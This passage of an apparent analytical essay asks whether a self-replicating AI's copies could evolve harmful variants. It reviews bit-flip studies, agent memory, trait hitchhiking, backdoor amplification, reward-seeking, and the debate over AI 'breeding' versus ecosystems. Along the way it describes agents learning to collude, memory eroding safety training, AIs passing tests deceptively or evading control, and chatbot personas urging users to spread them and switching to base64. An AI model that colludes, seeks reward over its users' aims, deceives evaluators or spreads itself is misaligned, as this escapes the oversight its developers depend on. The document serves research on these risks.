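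Google has since published more detailed figures. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about one chip in 1,000 causes silent errors. Rates on 11 computing platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. In tests, the median faulty processor gave a wrong result about once every 1,200 hours, and faulty AI chips did so slightly more often. A data centre with a million chips would have about 1,000 faulty ones, which would make about 20 silent errors a day. Faulty chips are difficult to find in advance. On one platform, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines.

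If a faulty chip damaged a weight file while copying it, comparing the copy's hash with the original's would almost certainly reveal the damage, but this method cannot detect a mistake in a calculation whose correct answer nobody knows.

### What random damage does to a language model

Most single-bit flips have no visible effect. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits while six small language models were running. An average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text with one flip, and 85.6% did with eight.

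In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in the weights and calculations of three larger models and gave them 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any test.

The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers usually store a weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Flipping the last bit of the digits barely changes the weight, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent can make it tens of thousands of times larger. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, flips in that position during calculations reduced a model's accuracy from 84% to 63%.

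This probably explains why two experiments with many flips gave such different results. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small model. Only 26 trials ruined the model, and most left it nearly normal. The model's weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. When Wen and colleagues damaged models that write computer code, flip rates above about one per billion bits turned all the corrupted answers into gibberish.

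Models also vary in how well they tolerate losing weights. Developers can remove about half of a large model's weights with little loss of ability if they choose them well, but removing one particular weight makes some models produce gibberish.

Wen and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, none of which involves a new goal: faulty reasoning in fluent text, drifting between languages, stopping too early, and gibberish. Faulty reasoning was the most common type at low error rates, and gibberish at high ones.

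Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in the intermediate results that a model had stored while reading its instructions. Of the responses the model had originally got right on a difficult multiple-choice test, 64% changed after a flip, but only 3.8% became wrong. The wrong answers were hard to notice because they looked like ordinary mistakes and were mostly on questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong anyway.

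In another of their tests, they instructed the model to refuse requests for medical advice. In 12 of 2,670 trials with one kind of flip, the damaged model refused but then made a medical claim. This is a small example of a broken brake, since the model could still write normally but no longer fully obeyed a restriction. The damage was in stored results that many conversations shared, so it could affect all of them until the computer cleared that memory. If an AI duplicated its running copies along with their memory, it could pass on the damage.

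The closest result to a changed goal came from deliberate damage. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, chose bit flips to make models give harmful replies. The flips had that effect, but they also cut the models' average accuracy to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips, so a model damaged this way would be a poor defector.

So these experiments show no sign that random damage can give a model a coherent new goal and leave its abilities intact. They are not conclusive, because the researchers mostly measured accuracy and used models much smaller than today's best. But changing a goal without harming anything else would probably require many coordinated changes to the weights, which random errors are very unlikely to produce.

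### Encrypting the instructions

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed a way to stop tiny self-copying machines from evolving. According to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the designers would encrypt the copying instructions so that flipping any one bit scrambled all of them. Each machine would pass the encrypted instructions to its offspring. A copying error would then produce a machine that could not work at all, instead of a slightly different one that might spread.

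Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a related safeguard, a checksum that halts construction or makes the machine destroy itself if its instructions have changed. They also quote Yudkowsky's observation that living things tolerate small changes because they evolved through them, while human designs tend to break. Most computer programs, including Hintze's first genome, are fragile in this way, but neural networks are more like living things. Most single bit flips leave a working model, so the designer of a self-copying AI would have to make it fragile on purpose.

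This is possible with model weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of storing one block of weights from the Llama 3 8B model. One flipped bit changed one weight in ordinary storage, but a simulated flip changed 16.77 million weights, or 99.99% of the block, when each part of the file depended on the parts before it.

Unlike a hash, this kind of encrypted storage does not depend on a separate check that could fail. But it makes a copy useless even when the error would otherwise have been harmless, so an AI would probably use a hash as well, to find the damaged file and replace it. The AI also has to decrypt the weights to use them, and errors can alter the decrypted version in memory. Encryption therefore prevents inherited errors only if the AI makes every new copy from the encrypted file.

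### Faults outside the instructions

A machine can be faulty even if its instructions are perfect. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, on a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. Yudkowsky's "prions" are faults of this kind. His example is a lever that still works but has a defect that recurs in every lever made with its help.

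Software can have such faults too. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable code into machine code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly altered every new version of itself. Anyone who read the new version's human-readable code would find nothing wrong, because the compiler made the change while translating it. Thompson designed this fault, and an accident would be very unlikely to produce one so elaborate.

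In a data centre, AI copies would not usually inherit hardware faults, because a copy that starts on a different chip leaves the old chip's defects behind. The danger would be greater if the AI's factories built the machines for new factories, since a badly calibrated machine could then pass on its error. To spread, though, the error would also have to make factories multiply faster, and most manufacturing errors would slow them down. The AI could stop these errors from being passed on by measuring new parts against an independent standard instead of against the machine that made them.

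### Beyond the weight file

An AI can therefore copy its stored weights almost without error, so literal copying errors are a very unlikely source of defectors. The checking itself could still be faulty. As with the three voting controllers, having several chips check each copy would guard against a faulty chip but not against a mistake they all shared, such as a bug in the checking program.

Training a successor differs from copying because there is no correct file to compare the result with. Silent errors do occur in training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent errors, and that Google expected such an error every week or two while training Gemini.

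Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent errors. In the first experiment, the models' weights gradually drifted from those of a model trained on a healthy machine, although the training loss, the usual measure of progress, was almost identical. In the second, they trained an existing model further on sets of questions. On most of the faulty machines, the errors changed the model's answers no more than reshuffling the training examples did. But on one machine, an error near the end of training made the model get every question in one test wrong.

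Some training errors have lasting effects without causing an obvious problem at the time. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into different parts of the training calculations of two small models. Errors in the step that determines which words a model relates to one another barely affected the training loss at first, but caused some of the largest differences by the end. Their remedy is to do the step twice and compare the results. Together with their other protections, this made training at most 7% slower. A hash would not reveal such an error, because the AI would calculate the hash from the finished weights, which the error would already have affected.

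Faulty hardware thus adds a little to the variation among successors, but usually no more than the order of the training examples does. What a copy learns while running is even more clearly unprotected, because a copy with a perfect weight file can still pass on a harmful note.

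## Differences AI copies acquire after copying

Copies with identical weight files begin to differ as soon as they do different work. After a month, a copy that runs a port and a copy that designs vaccines will have different notes and tools, and perhaps different weights if the AI has trained them further. Either could then pass these differences on to the copies it makes.

Animals mostly cannot pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what each generation of animals learns is lost when it dies, so only genetic changes carry over. Humans pass on a fraction of their learning. An AI copy could pass on everything it has learned by duplicating a few files. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that it drove evolution.

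*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that modify themselves and divides what such an agent can change into its weights, the text it works from, its tools, and the structure that determines which steps it takes and in what order. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division. A change in any of these could matter for selection if new copies inherit it and it affects how many copies the AI makes.

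### Memory

A language model's behaviour depends on the text in its context, so a record of past events can change what it does while its weights stay the same. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such a record can shift a model's habits. The models solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or by using a coding tool, which had a penalty of 0.7 points but was often necessary for hard problems. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

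The researchers first trained some of the models to use the tool. Each model then worked on easy problems and kept a record of its choices and rewards, which it read before the next round. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested each model on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start | After five rounds | Correct answers, start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
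| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of tool use | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for tool use | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 32% | 25% |

The models with extra training began ahead of the one without it and ended slightly behind. A new copy would inherit the habit of skipping the tool only if it received the record, so deleting the record would undo the whole change.

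None of this shows that the models acquired a new goal. They were given only problems that did not need the tool, and they learned to avoid it even on harder problems that did. The models are also small, and a more capable AI might not generalise from easy problems to hard ones in this way.

The new habit could still affect which copies an AI duplicates. On an easy problem, a copy that reasons directly and gets the answer right earns a net 1.0 points, while one that uses the tool earns 0.5. On a hard problem, using the tool increases a copy's expected net score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. An AI that judged its copies mostly on easy problems and duplicated the highest scorers would therefore spread the bad habit of skipping the tool.

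A habit can also spread without any copying. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. In one version, colluders gained 20% if at least four agents colluded and lost 20% if fewer did, while agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Every agent could see what the others had done and earned. With this threshold, one method of training against collusion had cut the initial collusion rate from 77% to 57%, and another had cut it to 36%.

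When only two or four colluders were needed, early successes encouraged others to join, and collusion rose over the three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion, often almost stopping it. In one run that required four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The earlier calculations of takeover time included only a defector's descendants, so they could greatly underestimate how fast a harmful habit spreads among copies that learn from one another.

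But experience does not always erode training. In a bargaining experiment, agents had to push a price up or down according to their assigned role. Over six rounds, violations of these roles rose among agents without extra training but stayed low among those trained to keep to their roles.

There is also some evidence that memory can weaken safety training in particular. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that this happened as agents accumulated memories. It also reports various unintended changes even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025.

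### Instructions and tools

A copy that starts a helper usually writes the helper's instructions. If the helper passes them on to its own helpers, a careless sentence in them becomes heritable. Instructions can change a copy's behaviour completely, because they may define its job. They can also affect copying directly by specifying when the copy should ask for help. But they are usually short and readable, so an AI could compare them with an approved version.

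A tool is harder to judge because its effects depend on when copies use it. Suppose a copy writes a program that estimates how much hardware a job needs and always rounds up. Copies that inherit the program would get more hardware and could start more helpers, although none of them had decided to ask for more than it needed. If every copy used it, they would all waste hardware, but no lineage would gain on the others. If lineages had different tools, selection could favor those whose tools got them more hardware.

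Lin and colleagues describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool stays in an agent's collection because it is also useful. They are more worried about agents that can rewrite their own structure, because the safety checks are part of that structure. Such an agent might remove a check to save time, even if it never meant to make itself less safe.

Saved changes also make restarts less effective, because an agent that modifies itself may already have copied a harmful instruction into its memory or built a tool around it. Lin and colleagues tested one such agent with 40 deliberate attacks, and its security scanner blocked only one. This is evidence that harmful changes can get past a scanner, but it doesn't measure how often they would arise by accident.

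### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, alters the weights, so every copy made from the new weight file inherits the changes. An AI might fine-tune its copies in a vaccine laboratory on a year of experiments because the records had become too long for each copy to read. An unwanted change is harder to find in the weights than in the records, because nobody can read the weights as they could read the records.

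Even identical training can have very different results. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a project, which it calls mostly a toy, that trained a small model in 60 separate runs on the same questions in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, and training made the kinds of answer it had rated highly more likely. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a rating, and half used another. Otherwise the runs differed only by chance, for example in which answers the model gave early on.

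The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. The trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama 3, a different company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed to have feelings, one was a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Each version was fairly consistent across different questions, so its answers weren't just random. But when a model grades itself, nothing corrects its drift. If an AI graded all its copies by the same outside standard, they would probably differ less.

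Copies might also influence one another through training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a "student" model trained on text from a "teacher" model. The student picked up the teacher's intentions even though the researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. In other experiments, a student came to share its teacher's favourable view of a subject even though AI filters had screened the text, in some cases for that specific subject. If a copy with a changed goal wrote training examples for other copies, it might pass on some of that change through text that looked harmless.

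### How training selects traits

Training involves a kind of selection of its own. In reinforcement learning, a model gives many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes what happens to any trait of the answers:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

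The population here is the set of possible answers. T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly one answer shows it, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The last term is zero for any trait that depends only on the words of the question and answer, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model gives it. Only the covariance remains, so a trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to gain probability.

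Training can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't check for it. Suppose a grader checks only for correctness, half of a model's answers are flattering, and the flattering answers happen to be correct more often. If a training step raises the probability of each flattering answer by 10% and lowers that of every other answer by 10%, the flattering share rises from 50% to 55%. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

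The researchers tested the equation on a model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each accompanied by another person's suggested answer, and was rewarded only for correct answers. The suggestions were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model towards that answer, and the equation closely predicted how this changed over 100 training steps. In a simpler simulation, a trait increased if it tended to accompany good answers, decreased if it tended to accompany bad ones, and could not spread if no answer had it at the start.

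A trait that starts out very rare can become common through training. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted in a model a habit of consulting an outside source that always supplied the right answer. The habit appeared in at most 0.2% of cases, so a check of 100 answers would have had at least an 82% chance of missing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised it to between 40% and 98% on questions like those in training, because consulting the source earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The source could also give the model biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that remained when the model no longer consulted it. The experiment shows how strongly training can amplify a rare trait, but because Zhang planted the habit on purpose, it doesn't show how often a harmful trait would be present otherwise.

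### Seeking reward

Almost any training might strengthen an AI's tendency to work out what the grader wants and provide it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Pleasing the grader brings reward on every kind of task, including those where a trick for solving one kind of puzzle is useless.

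The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out rarer, as long as the training is varied enough. If a singleton trained its copies on every kind of work in the world, their training would be about as varied as possible.

Tests on real models have given conflicting results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking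 may therefore depend on the model or the details of its training.

If an AI's copies became reward-seekers, they would no longer share a goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions. Like copies that want to keep themselves running, reward-seeking copies could have identical weights and still have no reason to help one another.

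Reward would also help determine which copies multiplied. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) observes that training loops already carry rewarded instances into the next round and drop the rest, and that customers give their next job to the instance that completed the last one. In some test environments, an automatic scorer checks only whether an instance completed the task, so one that breaks a rule to finish gets the same reward as one that finishes within the rules.

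For today's AI models, most of this selection takes place before release. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that if AIs keep learning after release, selection continues, so a prediction about their motives has to specify a time. A singleton whose copies never stopped learning would have to keep inspecting their goals.

### How learning changes the speed of evolution

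Selection among copies with fixed traits has to wait for a useful variant to appear and then for its descendants to multiply. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare this with two faster processes. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any given generation. If the first succeeds with probability p and members of a lineage choose it with probability f, the lineage grows fastest when f equals p. Otherwise, the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is:

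R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.9 and f is 0.5, R is about 0.37, so this lineage typically falls behind the best possible one by about 31% each generation.

In the Darwinian version of the model, f is fixed at birth and the population improves only as better lineages outgrow the rest. This can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are very rare at first. In the Lamarckian version, individuals adjust f by learning and pass on the improved value, so the population no longer depends on those rare individuals. In the third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them, and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

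These results make the earlier worked example, in which a one-in-a-billion copying error took years to occur, a poor guide to copies that learn. Such copies could change in useful or harmful ways within days.

Fast testing is a disadvantage if the tests are wrong. Suppose the best value of f is 0.9 but the evaluator believes it is 0.5. Measured performance keeps improving as the agents approach 0.5, while their real loss settles at 31% a generation, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. Lo and Zhao add that natural selection can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes. That would not restore a singleton's original goal, because natural selection favors lineages that grow faster, whatever their goals.

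### Learning or staying the same

An AI could avoid nearly all of these differences by starting every copy from the master copy and discarding what each copy had learned when it shut down. If each copy ran for a day and spent its first hour learning about local conditions, the AI would lose about 4% of its working time to relearning. That loss is tolerable, but some knowledge takes longer than a day to acquire. A copy that ran a hospital would need to remember last month's patients, and one that studied the climate would need the results of experiments that had taken years. New copies would also repeat their predecessors' mistakes until the AI changed the master copy.

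A self-replicating AI might instead pool what its copies learn, with a central reviewer testing each lesson before adding it to the master copy. This kind of pooling already works well in mathematics. Lo and Zhao describe work that OpenAI announced in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents shared intermediate findings and built on one another's promising results. After about 88 hours, the agents reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check, and then checking it, took another 17 hours.

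A mathematical proof is unusually easy to verify because a computer can confirm every step. A lesson such as "this supplier exaggerates" or "ask for extra hardware early" can't be checked this way. The reviewer would have to try it and see what happened, and a harmful lesson might do well in the trial.

The reviewing would probably be manageable. If a million copies each reported ten lessons a day and each review took a minute, about 7,000 copies, or 0.7% of the population, could do the work. Mistakes would be a bigger problem. If one lesson in 10,000 were harmful and the reviewers caught 99.9% of those, one would still get through each day and reach every new copy. Stricter reviewers would reject more good lessons. When Zhang had AI auditors look for the planted habit, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

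Pooling also leads copies to apply lessons where they do not hold. "Skip the tool" was good advice for Han and colleagues' easy problems, and a reviewer who tested it on similar problems would have approved it. The reviewer would have caught the mistake only by testing the lesson on problems unlike those that produced it. The AI could keep some lessons local, such as by sharing lessons about the port only with copies working there, but the local groups would then inherit different lessons.

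How the AI stores lessons affects how easily it can correct them. It can read a written lesson and delete it without disturbing the others. Lin and colleagues point out that changes to weights can't be reversed as precisely. The AI could go back to an older weight file, but it would lose everything else it had learned since. A cautious AI might therefore keep new lessons as text for a long time and retrain the master copy only occasionally, although its copies would then spend more of their time reading.

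## Whether today's AI populations are evolving

AI companies and their users already run large populations of models and agents. These differ from one another, pass on some of their traits and multiply at different rates. Researchers disagree about whether natural selection is already shaping them, and whether it would favour AIs that act against people. Studying these populations can show whether self-spreading variants arise among AIs, but not whether a singleton could suppress them, because the populations have many owners and no common goal.

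### Competition among firms

Hendrycks argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions. AIs vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different jobs. New AIs resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs, training data and weights, and copy what works for their rivals. Some AIs spread further than others because more people adopt them.

The traits that help an AI spread may be bad for people. An AI can become popular by being useful or by merely seeming useful. An AI so entangled in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive will probably run for longer than one that is easy to switch off. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish if they increase an AI's spread at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. One careful developer cannot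 solve the problem by building an unselfish AI, because a less careful rival's AI may outcompete it.

Hendrycks supports this with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems learned from data, and developers sometimes discovered a system's abilities only after releasing it. This history is good evidence that competition can favour AIs that are harder to oversee, but weaker evidence that it favours selfish ones, since an AI can be hard to understand without promoting its own spread.

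A singleton would have no rivals pushing it to take such risks, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this kind of selection. But selection could favor some of the traits he lists even without rivals, if the selector makes mistakes. If a singleton hesitated to shut down copies that had made themselves hard to replace, those copies would still last longer.

### Selection by breeders

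In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet to support such a worrying conclusion. Dogs meet them, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. They think selection tends to produce selfishness when it is "blind", meaning that no intelligent agent decides what to select for. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

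They rely on a later book by Godfrey-Smith, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the standard case in some respects and far from it in others:

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Today's AI models | A singleton's copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of variation | Random mutation and mating | Random mutation and mating | Design and training | Learning and redesign |
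| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Parents | Many earlier models, including rivals' | A parent, a master copy or pooled lessons |
| Typical change per generation | Small | Small | Often large | None to very large |
| Who chooses the parents | Nobody | Breeders | Companies and users | The AI |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI models are domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. For example, an army could select them for lethality, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

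Competition between companies need not make AI more selfish either, if customers and regulators reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its developers do not understand how it works. They point out that breeders did not understand inheritance either, although their ignorance had risks. Potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties by accident.

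Boudry and Friederich's answer is less convincing about deception. An AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich say this scenario seems to presuppose a selfish AI, so it cannot explain how selfishness arises. But developers, like breeders, can select only for what they can observe, so an AI can pass a test for the wrong reasons without wanting anything for itself. In Eicher's simulation, selection by test scores made deceptive beliefs more common even though no model was trying to deceive anyone.

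Boudry and Friederich also consider AIs that direct their own evolution. They see no reason why such an AI would leave the process to blind selection when it could plan its successors. A singleton that planned its successors would be its own breeder, though it would still have to rely on imperfect tests.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Tierra is an ecosystem in this sense, though Ray kept it inside a computer. The distinction is nearly the same as that between domestic and feral animals.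 The two sides disagree mainly about how safe breeding is and how close today's AI is to an ecosystem.

The disagreement is narrow in the case of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. It picks an agent, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the result. Successful agents can become parents, and the changes can improve their ability to modify themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Although people chose the standard it evolves towards, this population is evolving, because it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: the agents differ, offspring inherit most of a parent's code, and better scores bring more offspring.

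The biologists object to the comparison with dogs mainly because breeders of domestic animals selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, such as coat colour or milk. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes them more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control. This is a poor comparison because skill at chess, unlike skill at planning and writing software, does not help an AI evade anyone. But Boudry is right that selecting for an ability does not automatically create a motive to misuse it. The motive would have to come from something else, such as training that rewards an AI for pleasing its grader.

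Another objection is that nobody controls AI breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then select for holding users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacks. Boudry compares this to the thousands of independent breeders who produced many different kinds of dog. He argues that if breeders' aims vary, AIs are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. A singleton could make all these decisions centrally. If it instead let each port or laboratory choose which copies to duplicate, it would also have many breeders, and a copy would need to be chosen by only one of them.

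The sides also disagree about the effect of AIs borrowing from one another. Boudry and Friederich think borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find it worrying, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and a language model might similarly work out what it needs to survive and look for code that provides it.

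Both claims can be true. If a successful trait quickly spreads to every lineage, no lineage keeps an advantage for long, but the trait becomes common much faster. A singleton that watched only for fast-growing lineages could therefore miss a harmful habit that its copies were learning from one another.

There is more agreement that incomplete control favours AIs that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the research centre's announcement, central human control of AI reproduction therefore has to be complete. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, but he expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But an AI's copies might do better than most parasites, because they could anticipate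 the defenders' next move.

### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for the same journal, which published it in July with a reply from the three researchers. Müller and colleagues write that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 100,000 tasks would reveal no such failure. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm.

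Boudry also responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He accepts that people may be able to judge AIs only by their outward behaviour, but says the same was true of nearly all breeding until recently.

Boudry's most important claim is that once a language model is in use, nothing about its future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern, by contrast, evolved because it helped the moth's ancestors survive. Boudry's claim is too strong. In his earlier essay, he says that pressure from companies, consumers and regulators has made AIs helpful to the point of sycophancy. If flattery helps a model attract users, and developers base later models on popular ones, flattery does affect what spreads, even if the model has no interest in the outcome.

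Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into something regulators can check. They would assess whether an AI system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist and can be inherited, what can change them, what determines which versions survive, and what access the system has to the outside world. The first four criteria closely match the conditions for natural selection.

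Their letter also proposes that developers keep lineage records for prompts, memories and tools, much as breeders keep pedigrees. It would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. The letter calls for measurable thresholds, but these prohibitions don't include any. A useful quantity to measure would be the average number of successors that each unauthorised copy leaves.

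Despite their differences, the two sides agree on one policy. Boudry endorses the researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### Personas that users pass on

The best-known candidate for an AI ecosystem consists of text. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other sites belonging to people who seemed to have "awakened" a character in a chatbot. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas, because they often wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Almost none appeared before January 2025, and their numbers rose sharply at the start of April. Most began in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Lopez thinks a late March update to the model is a likelier cause of the rise than the memory feature OpenAI added in April, because the update fits the timing better.

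Many personas encouraged their users to help them spread. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer files that described one persona so that it could continue in a new conversation. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of the personas it tracked went on to organise a project, such as spreading seeds. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that users moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, Claude and other companies' models.

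The personas and the seeds visibly vary, but the evidence for inheritance is mixed. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer ChatGPT model, about half produced a persona of the right general kind. But personas may resemble one another because language models tend to produce such characters, not because one descends from another. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the personas became common. That model could not have learned the behaviour from their posts. To demonstrate inheritance, researchers would have to show that personas from one seed resemble each other more than they resemble personas from other seeds.

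Differences in fitness between seeds are an assumption. Some seeds probably spread further than others, but Lopez did not count each seed's successors or test whether its wording affected how far it spread. A seed might spread further simply because a popular account posted it.

People also do most of the copying. One user joked that they were being used as "copy and paste bots". A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Selection could still occur if users pass on some texts and ignore others, whatever their reasons. But the users would then be acting as breeders, even if they did not see themselves that way.

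A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that what spreads is the pattern of text, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could sincerely want to help its user while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming people. The same could be true of an AI's copies. Questioning a copy about its intentions, or even reading them directly, would not reveal whether a note it passes on makes later copies multiply to the detriment of the original goal.

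The post also predicts that, if selection is strong, different strains of persona should emerge for different routes of spread. A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user should become fairly harmless, because it needs that user to keep functioning. One that spreads through the training data of future models could do more damage, because it needs its user only until the text is online. According to the post, if the personas still look much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

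The larger the advantage, the sooner such differences would appear. If a new seed starts as 1% of all seeds, spreads 20% better than the rest and has one generation a week, it needs about 25 weeks to reach half. With a 3% advantage, it needs about three years. So a lack of change by late 2026 would be evidence against large advantages, but not against small ones.

This population is a poor test of a singleton's defences because the personas moved between models that no single company controlled. OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4o, but a persona could survive on another company's model. A singleton would control every model its copies used, so it could search them all for a harmful text and delete it everywhere, if it recognised the text as harmful.

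### Text passed between AIs

Some personas also exchange messages with each other, often through users who paste one chatbot's reply into another's conversation. In one exchange that Lopez describes, the personas switched to base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The models did the encoding themselves and made mistakes that corrupted some of the text. These copying errors produced variation, but Lopez does not report whether later messages repeated the errors or whether any version spread further than another.

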